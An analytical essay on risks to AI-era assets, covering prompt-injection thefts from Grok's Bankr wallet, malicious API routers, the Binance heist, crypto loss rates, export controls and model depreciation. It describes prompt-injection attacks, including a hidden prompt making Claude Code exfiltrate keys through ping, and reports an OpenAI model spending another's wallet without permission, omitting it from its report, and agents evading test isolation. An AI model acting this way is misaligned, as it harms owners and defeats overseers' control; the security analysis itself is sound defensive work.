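A language model receives its owner's instructions as text, just like everything else it reads. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a web page, an email or a social media post and hope that the agent obeys it, which is called prompt injection. AI agents are less reliable than human assistants at recognizing that an instruction such as "send all your money to this account" came from a stranger and not from their employer.

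In May 2026 an attacker used this weakness to take the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that creates one for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, carries out trades that people request in posts on X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker arranged for the wallet to have wider transfer privileges and then posted a coded message. Grok's reply led Bankrbot to transfer the money.

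The attacker got 3 billion units of a minor cryptocurrency, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr's founder, about 80% of the funds later came back and the rest was in dispute. At the lower valuation, about $30,000 was still missing.

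A larger incident followed on 19 May. Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets. The company locked down its system and promised to refund all losses. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* also reports that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. Yu linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker, but the victims may have lost more or less than that.

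The May thefts were partly failures of AI, because an agent that understood the situation would not have helped the thieves. But Bankr had also let a chatbot's public post move money without anyone confirming it. A bank that paid out on a customer's word without confirmation would also lose money to people who tricked its customers, even if those customers were intelligent.

The theft from Grok's wallet is also the closest case so far to an AI losing its own property. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money. The attacker took the money without taking over that account or touching Grok's weights, and Grok worked normally afterwards.

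Other hijackers attack the connection between an agent and its model, so they don't need to fool the model. Many developers connect their agents to AI models through a router, a service that passes requests to several AI companies and sends back the replies. The router can read everything that goes through it, including passwords, and can alter a reply before the agent receives it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. They planted passwords and a cryptocurrency wallet of their own to see who would use them.

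| What the routers did | Number out of 428 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 9 | 2.1% |
| Used planted cloud-service credentials | 17 | 4.0% |
| Took money from the researchers' wallet | 1 | 0.2% |

A developer who picked ten of these routers at random would have had about a 19% chance of getting at least one that inserted malicious code. The true share of malicious routers may be higher, because two of those that Liu and colleagues caught acted maliciously only under certain conditions, and others may have escaped detection. But cheap and free services from such places may be worse than the ones large firms use. The figures also count routers, not traffic, so one popular malicious router could do more harm than a hundred obscure ones.

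Routers run by honest operators can also be dangerous if the operators are careless. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoy routers, and other people's agents sent work through them. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens of billed traffic and exposed 99 sets of credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, Codex was already running in a mode that lets it act without asking a human first, so a criminal in the researchers' position could have given it orders straight away.

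*Your Agent Is Mine* describes an ordinary security failure. The router changes the model's reply after the model has written it, so even a perfectly honest and intelligent model would not prevent the attack. The customer's software cannot cryptographically verify that a reply is what the model wrote. AI makes the consequences worse, because an agent acts on a false reply that a person might have questioned. Exposure is probably increasing, since *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that a growing share of agent traffic passes through at least one intermediary.

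This trade overlaps with the one that makes distillation possible. Anthropic found that resellers of access to Claude mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to detect. Someone who buys cheap access from such a reseller may therefore be both giving a stranger their passwords and helping to hide a distillation campaign.

### The Binance theft

By far the largest theft to involve an AI system at some stage was from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from its wallets, more than four times the previous record of $1.5 billion, set by the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, naming the group TraderTraitor, which it had also held responsible for the Bybit theft, as Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist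 on North Korea* (2026) reports. Two firms that trace cryptocurrency had reached the same conclusion within a day, but North Korea denies it.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's own account, published on 3 November. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program instead. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they invited another employee to a fake job interview and got malicious software onto that employee's work computer. On 20 October they used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of those engineers had permission to install software on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used stolen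 credentials to install software on the servers and took the money.

Binance replaced 98% of the missing assets within days, so its customers temporarily lost access to their money but lost very little of it. With help from other companies, it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Even if Binance recovers everything frozen, it will bear a loss of about $3.45 billion. A smaller exchange would have had to pass such a loss on to its customers. A single successful attack was enough to cause the loss, although Binance said it had stopped 57 other attacks with suspected links to North Korea that year.

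Experts disagree about how much AI helped the attackers. The day after the theft, before Binance had released its report, specialists quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said they saw no sign that AI had helped. In *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, Yaffe-Bellany and Volz quote Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of an AI security firm, who thinks North Korea could have done the same before modern AI. He adds that AI tools now let many more groups attempt such thefts. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, one of the two tracing firms, sees a larger role for AI. He says in The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* that the North Korean hackers' novel techniques suggest they use AI heavily.

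There is little public evidence for Carlsen's view. Chainalysis, the other tracing firm, pointed to thousands of rapid transactions after the theft as a sign of automation, but a simple program can move money quickly without AI. Saxe's two remarks fit the known facts better. If elite hackers could already do this, AI matters mainly because it may let less skilled hackers do the same.

Attackers can also use a victim's own AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, called the Binance hack the first large incident in which an attacker is publicly known to have done this (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He said the AI tool was the only new element. "None of it required a model," he said of the rest, which consisted of familiar tricks such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused passwords.

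Binance did not say what the AI tool was or how it helped the attackers reach the other computers, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. The attackers may have hijacked an AI agent by getting it to misuse its own permissions. Or they may have stolen an employee's access and just typed requests into a tool the employee was allowed to use, in which case the AI was not at fault.

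From what is known, Binance suffered an ordinary security failure that involved an AI tool. Binance gave one engineer's account too much power, and its signing software approved the withdrawals. Even the tampered download in June exploited people's eagerness to install AI tools, not a flaw in AI.

The theft from Grok's wallet, in which an AI's mistake was central, cost about one forty-thousandth as much as the Binance theft. The difference is poor evidence of which weakness is more dangerous, because few people have yet let an AI agent control billions of dollars. In an AI-run economy they would, and a mistake like Grok's could then cost as much as the Binance theft did.

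### Agents that take without being told to

AI agents are sometimes the intruders themselves. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that another OpenAI model used somebody else's wallet without permission to pay the fees for a software test, then left this out of its own report.

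The test tokens in that wallet had almost no cash value, but this is a clearer failure of AI than anything at Binance. Nobody had hijacked the model, and its logs show that it considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet and decided that spending nearly worthless tokens was acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace the owner's permission with its own opinion about what is harmful.

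This kind of taking doesn't fit the argument that AIs would respect property for fear of losing their own. The model owned nothing and wasn't trying to get rich. It needed the fees to finish a job OpenAI had given it, and would have had the same reason to take them if it had owned money it wasn't allowed to spend on the task. Fear of punishment might still have restrained it, but only if it expected somebody to notice. The model used the wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out on 25 September, when it audited old test runs. Without that audit, the wallet's owner might have noticed a small payment but never learned that an AI had made it.

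## How high loss rates could get, and what would lower them

An estimate of the hazard rate has to start from recorded thefts, which leave out any that nobody noticed. The best records are for cryptocurrency, which thieves can take entirely through software, much as they might take an AI agent's money. There are no comparable figures for thefts of model weights.

### What thieves take in a year

The tracing firm Chainalysis estimates that thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* (2025). CoinGecko's *2025 Annual Crypto Industry Report* (2026) puts the value of all cryptocurrency at $3.0 trillion at the end of that year, so the loss rate was about 0.11%.

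*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) reports losses of $8.74 billion by the end of October 2026, including $6.36 billion from Binance. Adding the November losses in Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November* brings the total to about $9.0 billion. According to CoinGecko, the value of crypto held fell to $2.4 trillion in March. *Spotumsatz sinkt trotz Erholung am Kryptomarkt* (Adrian, 2026) reports that it then fell to about $2.1 trillion in June and recovered to $2.96 trillion in September. These three figures and the one from the previous December average $2.6 trillion.

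| | Losses | Measured against | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency, 2025 | $3.4 billion | $3.0 trillion held | 0.11% |
| Cryptocurrency, January to November 2026 | $9.0 billion | $2.6 trillion held | 0.34% |
| The same months without Binance | $2.65 billion | $2.6 trillion held | 0.10% |
| Payment cards worldwide, 2024 | $33.4 billion | $51.9 trillion paid | 0.064% |
| All payments in the European Economic Area, 2024 | €4.2 billion | All money paid | 0.002% |

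The card figures come from Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), and the European ones from a joint report by the ECB and the European Banking Authority (2025). Both measure fraud as a share of money paid, while the cryptocurrency rates measure theft as a share of money held, so the two kinds of rate need converting before they can be compared.

Suppose a household keeps $5,000 in its account on average and spends $50,000 a year by card. If fraud takes 0.064% of card spending, it comes to $32 a year, or 0.64% of the balance, which is a higher loss rate than cryptocurrency's in 2026. The household is safe largely because card issuers and merchants absorb most of the loss. A bank can also cancel a card payment and often knows who received it. Nobody can cancel an ordinary bitcoin transfer, the thief may be in a country that won't help, and most owners have no insurer.

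The conversion matters even more for AI agents, which may trade much faster than people. An agent that spent its whole balance every day would lose about 23% of that balance a year at the card rate, and 0.7% at the European rate for all payments.

Some parts of cryptocurrency are far riskier than average. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of programs on a blockchain that lend or exchange money without a bank. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) cites Pigi Finance's estimate, based on five years of attacks, that flaws in these programs cost 3.37% of the assets in them each year. At that rate, a holder with average losses would have 71% of the original sum left after ten years. The estimate leaves out phishing and exchange collapses, so the full risk was higher.

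None of these rates is a forecast. A North Korean team stole 71% of the 2026 total in a single night, so that year is a poor guide to an average one. Trackers also disagree about what to count, and Frances reports totals for 2025 that range from $2.72 billion to $3.35 billion. More fundamentally, today's rates depend on how much money people entrust to software and how many thieves are skilled enough to steal it, and an AI-run economy would change both.

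### Copies protect against accidents and attract thieves

An owner who fears losing a model can keep several copies. If each of three copies has a 10% chance of destruction and the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if each copy has a 10% chance of theft, the chance that thieves get at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy to accidents | Chance that thieves get at least one |
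|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 65% |

The best number of copies depends on what each kind of loss would cost. Suppose a model's owner would lose $100 million if every copy were destroyed, and $50 million if a copy were stolen, because a rival could then sell the same work. Each copy has a 10% chance of destruction and a 1% chance of theft. The expected loss is $10.5 million with one copy, $2.0 million with two and $1.6 million with three. It rises to $2.0 million with four, because the fourth copy adds more expected loss from theft than it removes from destruction.

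That calculation assumes that accidents affect each copy independently. If there is also a 2% chance that a shared flaw destroys every copy at once, the owner of three copies has a 2.1% chance of losing everything, and the owner of a hundred still has a 2% chance. Keeping backups in different cities protects against a fire, but not against a faulty update sent to all of them at once.

Money can't be copied, but the key that controls it can. Keeping three copies of a key makes the owner less likely to be locked out but a thief more likely to get in. Owners can instead split control so that any two of three keys will move the money. If each key has a 10% chance of being lost and a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of a lockout and the chance of a theft are both 2.8%. This again assumes that the risks are independent. Key holders who all rely on one supplier's software can approve the same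 fraudulent transfer. The 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit came through an outside supplier, according to The Record.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even an agent that is rarely fooled is in danger, because it reads so much. Suppose it reads 1,000 web pages and messages a day, and one in a million contains a hidden instruction that works on it. It then has a 31% chance of being hijacked within a year. If it can spend everything its owner has, the owner faces a hazard of about 36% a year. If it is just as easy to hijack but can spend only 1% before a person checks the accounts, the expected loss falls to under 0.4% a year, close to the loss rate for cryptocurrency in 2026.

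*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Fernandes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should assume the model inside an agent may do anything at any time. Separate, ordinary code would check each action against a written policy before it is carried out. A stranger might still trick the agent into trying to send money, but the code would block the payment.

Researchers examined eleven attacks on real products to see which old rules of computer security would have helped. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have gone, and in at least six the agent had more access than its task required. In one attack, a prompt hidden in a code file made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, read secret keys on a developer's computer and send them out through "ping", a command for testing network connections. Claude Code normally asked a person to approve commands that could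 send data to unknown places, but Anthropic had wrongly listed ping as safe.

Based on these cases, Fernandes and colleagues expect basic mechanisms to stop "a large fraction" of attacks. They give no percentage because they reasoned about the attacks and did not rerun them with the defences in place. Ten of the eleven cases come from the work of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, so even an exact percentage would be weak evidence about attacks in general.

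Fernandes and colleagues recommend separating instructions from data, tracking where information goes and narrowing each agent's permissions, but all three still need research. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so a stranger's data can't simply run as a program. Language models have no such barrier, because everything they read arrives as one stream of text. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions inside text marked as data, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got around the training. Complete separation would also make agents less useful, because they sometimes need to follow instructions they find in data, such as when they learn to use a service from its manual.

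The same mixing makes it hard to track where information goes. The checking code could label everything from a payroll file and stop it from leaving the company. But once a model has read that file along with fifty other documents, its answer could contain something from any of them, so to be safe the code must give the answer all of their labels. Before long every answer carries every label, and the code must either block every answer or stop enforcing the labels.

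Narrow permissions are the most practical of the three today, but somebody has to turn a request such as "sort out my travel" into exact rules about which sites and amounts are allowed. Another AI model could write the rules, but nobody can yet prove that they would match the request, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

A more capable agent might also break out of its restrictions. In the OpenAI test that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they found that a shared service for downloading software would make requests for them. They used it to pass messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Fernandes and colleagues reply that OpenAI had left a gap in the barrier, so the incident doesn't prove that barriers fail. That is a fair reading of one incident, but they admit that closing every gap is difficult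 when agents depend on large shared services.

Figures from the security firm Blockaid support putting permissions first. In CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026), Blockaid attributes about $790 million of the $1.1 billion lost to the misuse of keys with special privileges. Flaws in code accounted for nearly four in five attacks but much less of the money. The article mentions one hijacking of an AI agent, at Bankr, which cost about $216,000, or 0.02% of the total.

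A secure chip can hold a key that no program can read, so an intruder can't steal the key and use it later. But a chip that signs every request from an agent will also sign requests from whoever has hijacked the agent, unless the chip enforces a spending limit. Such devices can also fail for many owners at once. CryptoPotato mentions a warning to users of the Coldcard Mk3, a device that stores bitcoin keys offline, after somebody took 594 bitcoin from 500 addresses.

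### Getting the money back

Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost $285 million in 12 minutes in April 2026. An hour's delay on large withdrawals would have given its staff a chance to stop most of them. Such a delay would hardly inconvenience a household buying a car, but it would cut into the profits of agents that make their money by trading in seconds.

Stolen money can be recovered more often than cryptocurrency's reputation suggests. Some companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them, and Frances cites a count of $3.03 billion frozen or returned in October 2026, nearly half of what thieves took that month. Most of it was Binance's. Victims of flawed code sometimes negotiate a return, according to Blockaid, while thieves with stolen keys usually get the money out of reach. Freezing money doesn't return it to its owner. The power to reverse thefts lowers the risk from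 thieves but raises the risk from officials and dishonest buyers, because whoever has it can also reverse honest payments.

European banks have reduced card fraud by requiring strong authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to the customer's phone. The ECB found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. Foreign sellers may be riskier anyway, so authentication probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It would also do little if an AI agent held both the password and the phone, because anyone who hijacked the agent would get both. A person would have to keep one of them, at least for large payments.

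Thieves have responded by persuading customers to make the payments themselves. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the area in 2024, mainly because of such scams. The owner of a hijacked AI agent is in much the same position, because the agent pays from the owner's account with valid credentials. Making the company that sold the agent pay part of the loss would give it more reason to make the agent hard to fool, and the company is better placed than most owners to find the fault. Nilson Report (2026) has already named autonomous buying agents as a new factor in card fraud, which had been falling.

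Insurance would spread the losses, but they are hard to price, as they have been in cryptocurrency. An insurer that covered the whole market in 2026, with premiums based on the previous year's loss rate, would have collected about $3 billion and faced $9 billion in claims. It might have done well for years before that. Binance and Bankr in effect insured their customers when they promised to cover their losses, but a company can repay only as much as its reserves allow.

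### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The number of thefts rose sharply in 2026. Frances counts 325 incidents in the first ten months, against 120 a year earlier, and Blockaid counts 18 in January and 57 in June. Protos reports a growing belief that AI is a major cause, particularly of attacks on small or old programs. It adds that AI also helps researchers spot thefts they would once have missed, so part of the increase may come from better detection.

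Yet the average theft was smaller. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) reports 207 attacks worth $972 million in the first half of the year, compared with 83 worth $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Even over the ten months to October, losses outside Binance were about 5% lower than a year earlier, and the average theft was about a third as large. Mitchell Amador of the security firm Immunefi told Protos that the security of DeFi programs had "improved dramatically". The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* quotes a similar view, that defenders can now detect attacks and sometimes reverse them.

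A simple calculation may explain how both trends can occur. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its developer looks for them before attackers do. If each side has a probability x of finding any particular flaw, attackers can use 100x(1 − x) of them. That is 9 flaws when x is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Better tools raise x, so giving them to both sides would make software less secure for a while and then much more secure. If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves even fewer for attackers when the developer looks first.

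Old software that nobody maintains never reaches the safer stage. Attackers can use 100 times as many flaws in it, and that number keeps rising as their tools improve. This fits reports of more attacks on small, neglected programs, whose owners can't afford constant repairs and which once held too little to interest an expert thief.

The calculation covers only flaws in code, but the largest losses of 2025 and 2026 began with attackers deceiving people. North Korean teams pose as recruiters or take jobs at the companies they plan to rob. AI can write a convincing recruiter's message in any language, and a software patch can't stop an employee from falling for a fake job offer. On present evidence, AI is helping defenders protect well-funded code and helping attackers with most other things, so hazard rates could fall for rich and careful owners and rise for everyone else.

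### When an owner's government is the hazard

The most important loss of use in 2026 came from a government order, which no security measure would have prevented. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or giving any foreign national access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

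The order followed reports of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used private letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but that a ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented. After a partial release to selected American organisations, the department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

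Anthropic lost about 19 days of sales, or 5% of a year's income from the two models, but this was not expropriation, because it kept its weights and its legal title throughout. If a model's best earning period lasts only six months, the same suspension takes a tenth of it. If one in five leading developers suffered such an order every year, the expected loss would be 20% × 5%, or 1% of annual income, three times the rate at which thieves took cryptocurrency in 2026. One event can't establish a rate, but the government has kept the power to issue another such order. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had to promise cooperation on future models, and that the department reserved the right to reconsider. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that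 the United States now has a licensing system in practice, because the government's new framework for the most advanced models is voluntary only in name.

Extra copies do not protect against this hazard, because an order applies to all of them. But an order stops only people who obey it. If a foreign thief had held the weights of Fable 5 that June, the thief could have kept using them while the owner could not sell them. The order may also have weakened defences elsewhere, because both models are unusually good at finding software flaws and their customers could no longer use them for that.

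Published rules and a right of appeal would make such losses easier to predict. Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second developer's model ready. But in the same month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A customer who had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI might have been unable to use either company's newest models.

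## How fast AI assets lose their value

An AI model can lose nearly all its value to a better or cheaper one, even if its owner avoids thieves and government orders. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from a model that checks contracts, and a rival releases one that does the same work for a tenth of the price. The company keeps its file and its legal title, but hardly anyone will pay for the model. No court would compensate the company, because its customers were free to leave.

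In the formula c/(r + h + d), this kind of loss is d, the rate at which an asset's income shrinks. For an AI model, d could be far larger than any plausible risk of theft.

### A thirteenfold fall every year

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

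If the price of a capability fell as fast as its cost, it would halve every ln 2/ln 13 = 0.27 years, or about 3.2 months. For an asset whose income shrank at that rate, d would be ln 13, or 2.56 a year. With r at 5% and no risk of theft, the asset would be worth about four and a half months of its present income, compared with 20 years of income if it never went out of date.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives the yearly rates that Epoch used for earlier technologies, from which the halving times follow:

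| Technology | Yearly fall in price or cost | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score, since 2023 | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 14 months |
| Computing, 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries, 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 4.7 years |
| Household electricity in the US, 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 14 years |

The price of an AI capability falls fastest when the capability is new. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, which halves the cost in about two months. Two years later, the cost falls by 32% a quarter and takes about five and a half months to halve. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it, but Pplware notes that the study didn't test this explanation.

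These figures probably overstate how fast actual prices fall, because developers may train models specifically for the tests and the calculation assumes customers always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job. *The Price of Progress* (2025) earlier estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The price businesses actually pay has fallen more slowly still. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that it dropped 41% per token between March and early September 2026, or by half about every eight months. However, a token from a new model can be worth more than one from an old model, so this isn't the price of a fixed capability.

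### Why a developer can outlive its models

A developer's income also depends on how much its customers buy. If the price halves and they buy three times as much, revenue rises by half. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, looked at businesses that pay their bills through the finance company Ramp. Their use of tokens grew 11.1-fold, and their spending on them grew 4.7-fold even though prices fell.

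That growth in spending has since nearly stopped. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that token spending on Ramp jumped 42% in July 2026 but rose only 1.5% across August and September, even though volumes kept rising. In Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Ramp's lead economist says the heaviest users are slowing their spending the most because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. Developers that charge by the token are directly exposed to this slowdown, and about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from metered use.

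Price cuts draw few customers away from rivals, though. Lisk (2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and estimated that a 10% price cut raises a model's use by only about 8%. If a rival of the same type (proprietary or open) cuts its price by 10%, the model loses little more than 1% of its use. Customers hardly switch at all between proprietary models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

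Customers' loyalty in the short run doesn't guarantee an AI company a lasting position. Tunguz (2025) reports that DeepSeek's share of open-model use fell from nearly 80% to 40% during 2025. Among businesses on Ramp, the share paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October 2026, while the share paying OpenAI was 40.6% at both the start and the end of that year.

A developer can outlast its models mainly because it replaces them itself. OpenAI made both o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so it was responsible for the most dramatic price fall in Epoch's report. Someone who owned only o3 would have lost almost everything, but OpenAI's shareholders also owned its replacement. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem because the leading developers keep making older levels of performance cheaper as well as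 reaching new ones.

Prices for the newest models have gone up. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

Constant upgrading is expensive. If a developer earns $10 billion before research costs but must spend $8 billion on new models just to keep its customers, only $2 billion is left for its owners. Investors call the $8 billion maintenance spending, and it reduces the owners' income even though it doesn't appear as a loss of property.

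### How long the best model stays ahead

The leading AI model now keeps its lead for weeks or months. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into a single score, OpenAI's o1-mini started a new series of records in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 overtook it after 96 days, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 after another 104, and o3 regained the lead for OpenAI 16 days later. The three models that were overtaken had led for an average of 72 days.

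Three intervals are a small sample, and some scores are too close to be sure which model was better. The intervals do show that a model and its maker can lose the lead at different times. OpenAI held first place for 200 days with two models and lost it for only 16 days.

A model can keep some of its value after losing first place, since most customers don't use the best one. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, found that at least 90% of tokens on OpenRouter come from models well below the best available. Free substitutes are a more serious threat. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. A developer that stopped improving its model might therefore have about a year before customers could get something similar for the cost of a gaming computer and electricity.

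### Old chips that rose in price

Many investors expected AI chips to lose their value quickly too. In December 2025 the rent for an H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, was about 70% below its peak, according to CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). Nvidia releases a better generation roughly every year. *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that because a data centre's power is limited, its owner may gain by replacing a working chip with a more efficient one.

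The investor Michael Burry accused the largest technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. He estimated that this would hide $176 billion of depreciation between 2026 and 2028.

Rents then rose, and by October 2026 they were 35% higher than in January for the H100, 120% higher for the newer B200 and 160% higher for the H200, according to figures from a venture capital firm in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reports that used B200s were worth 158% of their launch price in September. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after that chip's launch (Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*).

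Token prices can fall while chip prices rise, because a chip's revenue is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens it produces. If better software triples an old chip's output while the price of a token halves, the chip's revenue rises by 50%. Software progress that destroys the value of an old model can therefore increase chip owners' income, as long as chips are scarce. If chips were plentiful, competition would force their owners to pass the gain on to customers.

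Owners also keep old chips because the buildings that house them weren't built for the newest ones. An A100 system draws 6.5 kilowatts and fits into data centres designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's newest racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so an owner can't install them in the same hall without rebuilding it. Tom's Hardware points out that renting out the old chips is better than leaving the hall empty.

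The shortage may be starting to ease. Late in November SpaceX reportedly cut its rents for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20% to 35% (Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*). The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the latest Blackwells fell 10% that month (IBTimes UK, *'Actually Online Right Now'*). Elon Musk replied that rents for large, well-connected groups of chips were still rising. These prices swing a great deal. B200 rents had more than doubled in six weeks that spring, according to Tunguz.

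High rents during a shortage don't show how long a chip will stay useful. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes a chip's resale price from the cost of buying the same computing power today. If new chips can do the same work for a fifth of the money, the old one is economically obsolete even while it runs at full capacity, and its price could drop quickly once buyers can get enough new ones.

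The owners also disagree about useful lives. Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI, ARPU reports. Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years, which cut its reported depreciation for 2025 by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley (2026) in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*.

### Which firms disappear

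Turnover was much higher among Nvidia's early competitors than it is among today's leading AI developers. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post by someone who was there when Nvidia began, describes over thirty other start-ups trying to build graphics chips for personal computers. All but ATI failed, largely because Nvidia released better chips so quickly. If thirty firms shrank to one at a steady rate over ten years, each faced a hazard rate of about 34% a year.

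The evidence on AI firms is too patchy to calculate a comparable rate. OpenAI and Google have both lost the top place on Epoch's index and stayed in business. There are more signs of a shakeout among the smaller companies that buy chips and rent them out. Waters (2026) reports in *The Pump Before the Dump* that Microsoft is reducing the number of such suppliers it uses to a few, and that two of these companies, Radiant and Ori, have merged. Old chips rented well for most of 2026, so these companies' difficulties seem to come more from heavy borrowing than from obsolete equipment.

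An asset can also outlast the firm that paid for it. Feeley notes that many people who financed canals and railways lost money, while the canals and railways kept earning for decades under later owners. Data centres may follow that pattern. AI companies, however, have mostly outlasted their models.

### Whether owners should mind

Someone who owns a little of everything might barely notice how quickly AI firms replace one another. Suppose an investor has equal stakes in twenty AI firms, and each year five are ruined while the other fifteen gain 50% in value. The investor's wealth still grows by 12.5% a year. A founder who owns only one of the firms, with the same odds, has just a 24% chance of lasting five years. This rapid turnover is ordinary competition, and the investor also benefits from it as a customer.

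But the investor is safe only if the portfolio includes the firms that ruin the others. If those are private start-ups that outsiders can't buy into, a fund that holds every listed company could still lose most of its value. The investor's shares also wouldn't gain if competition meant that customers got the whole benefit.

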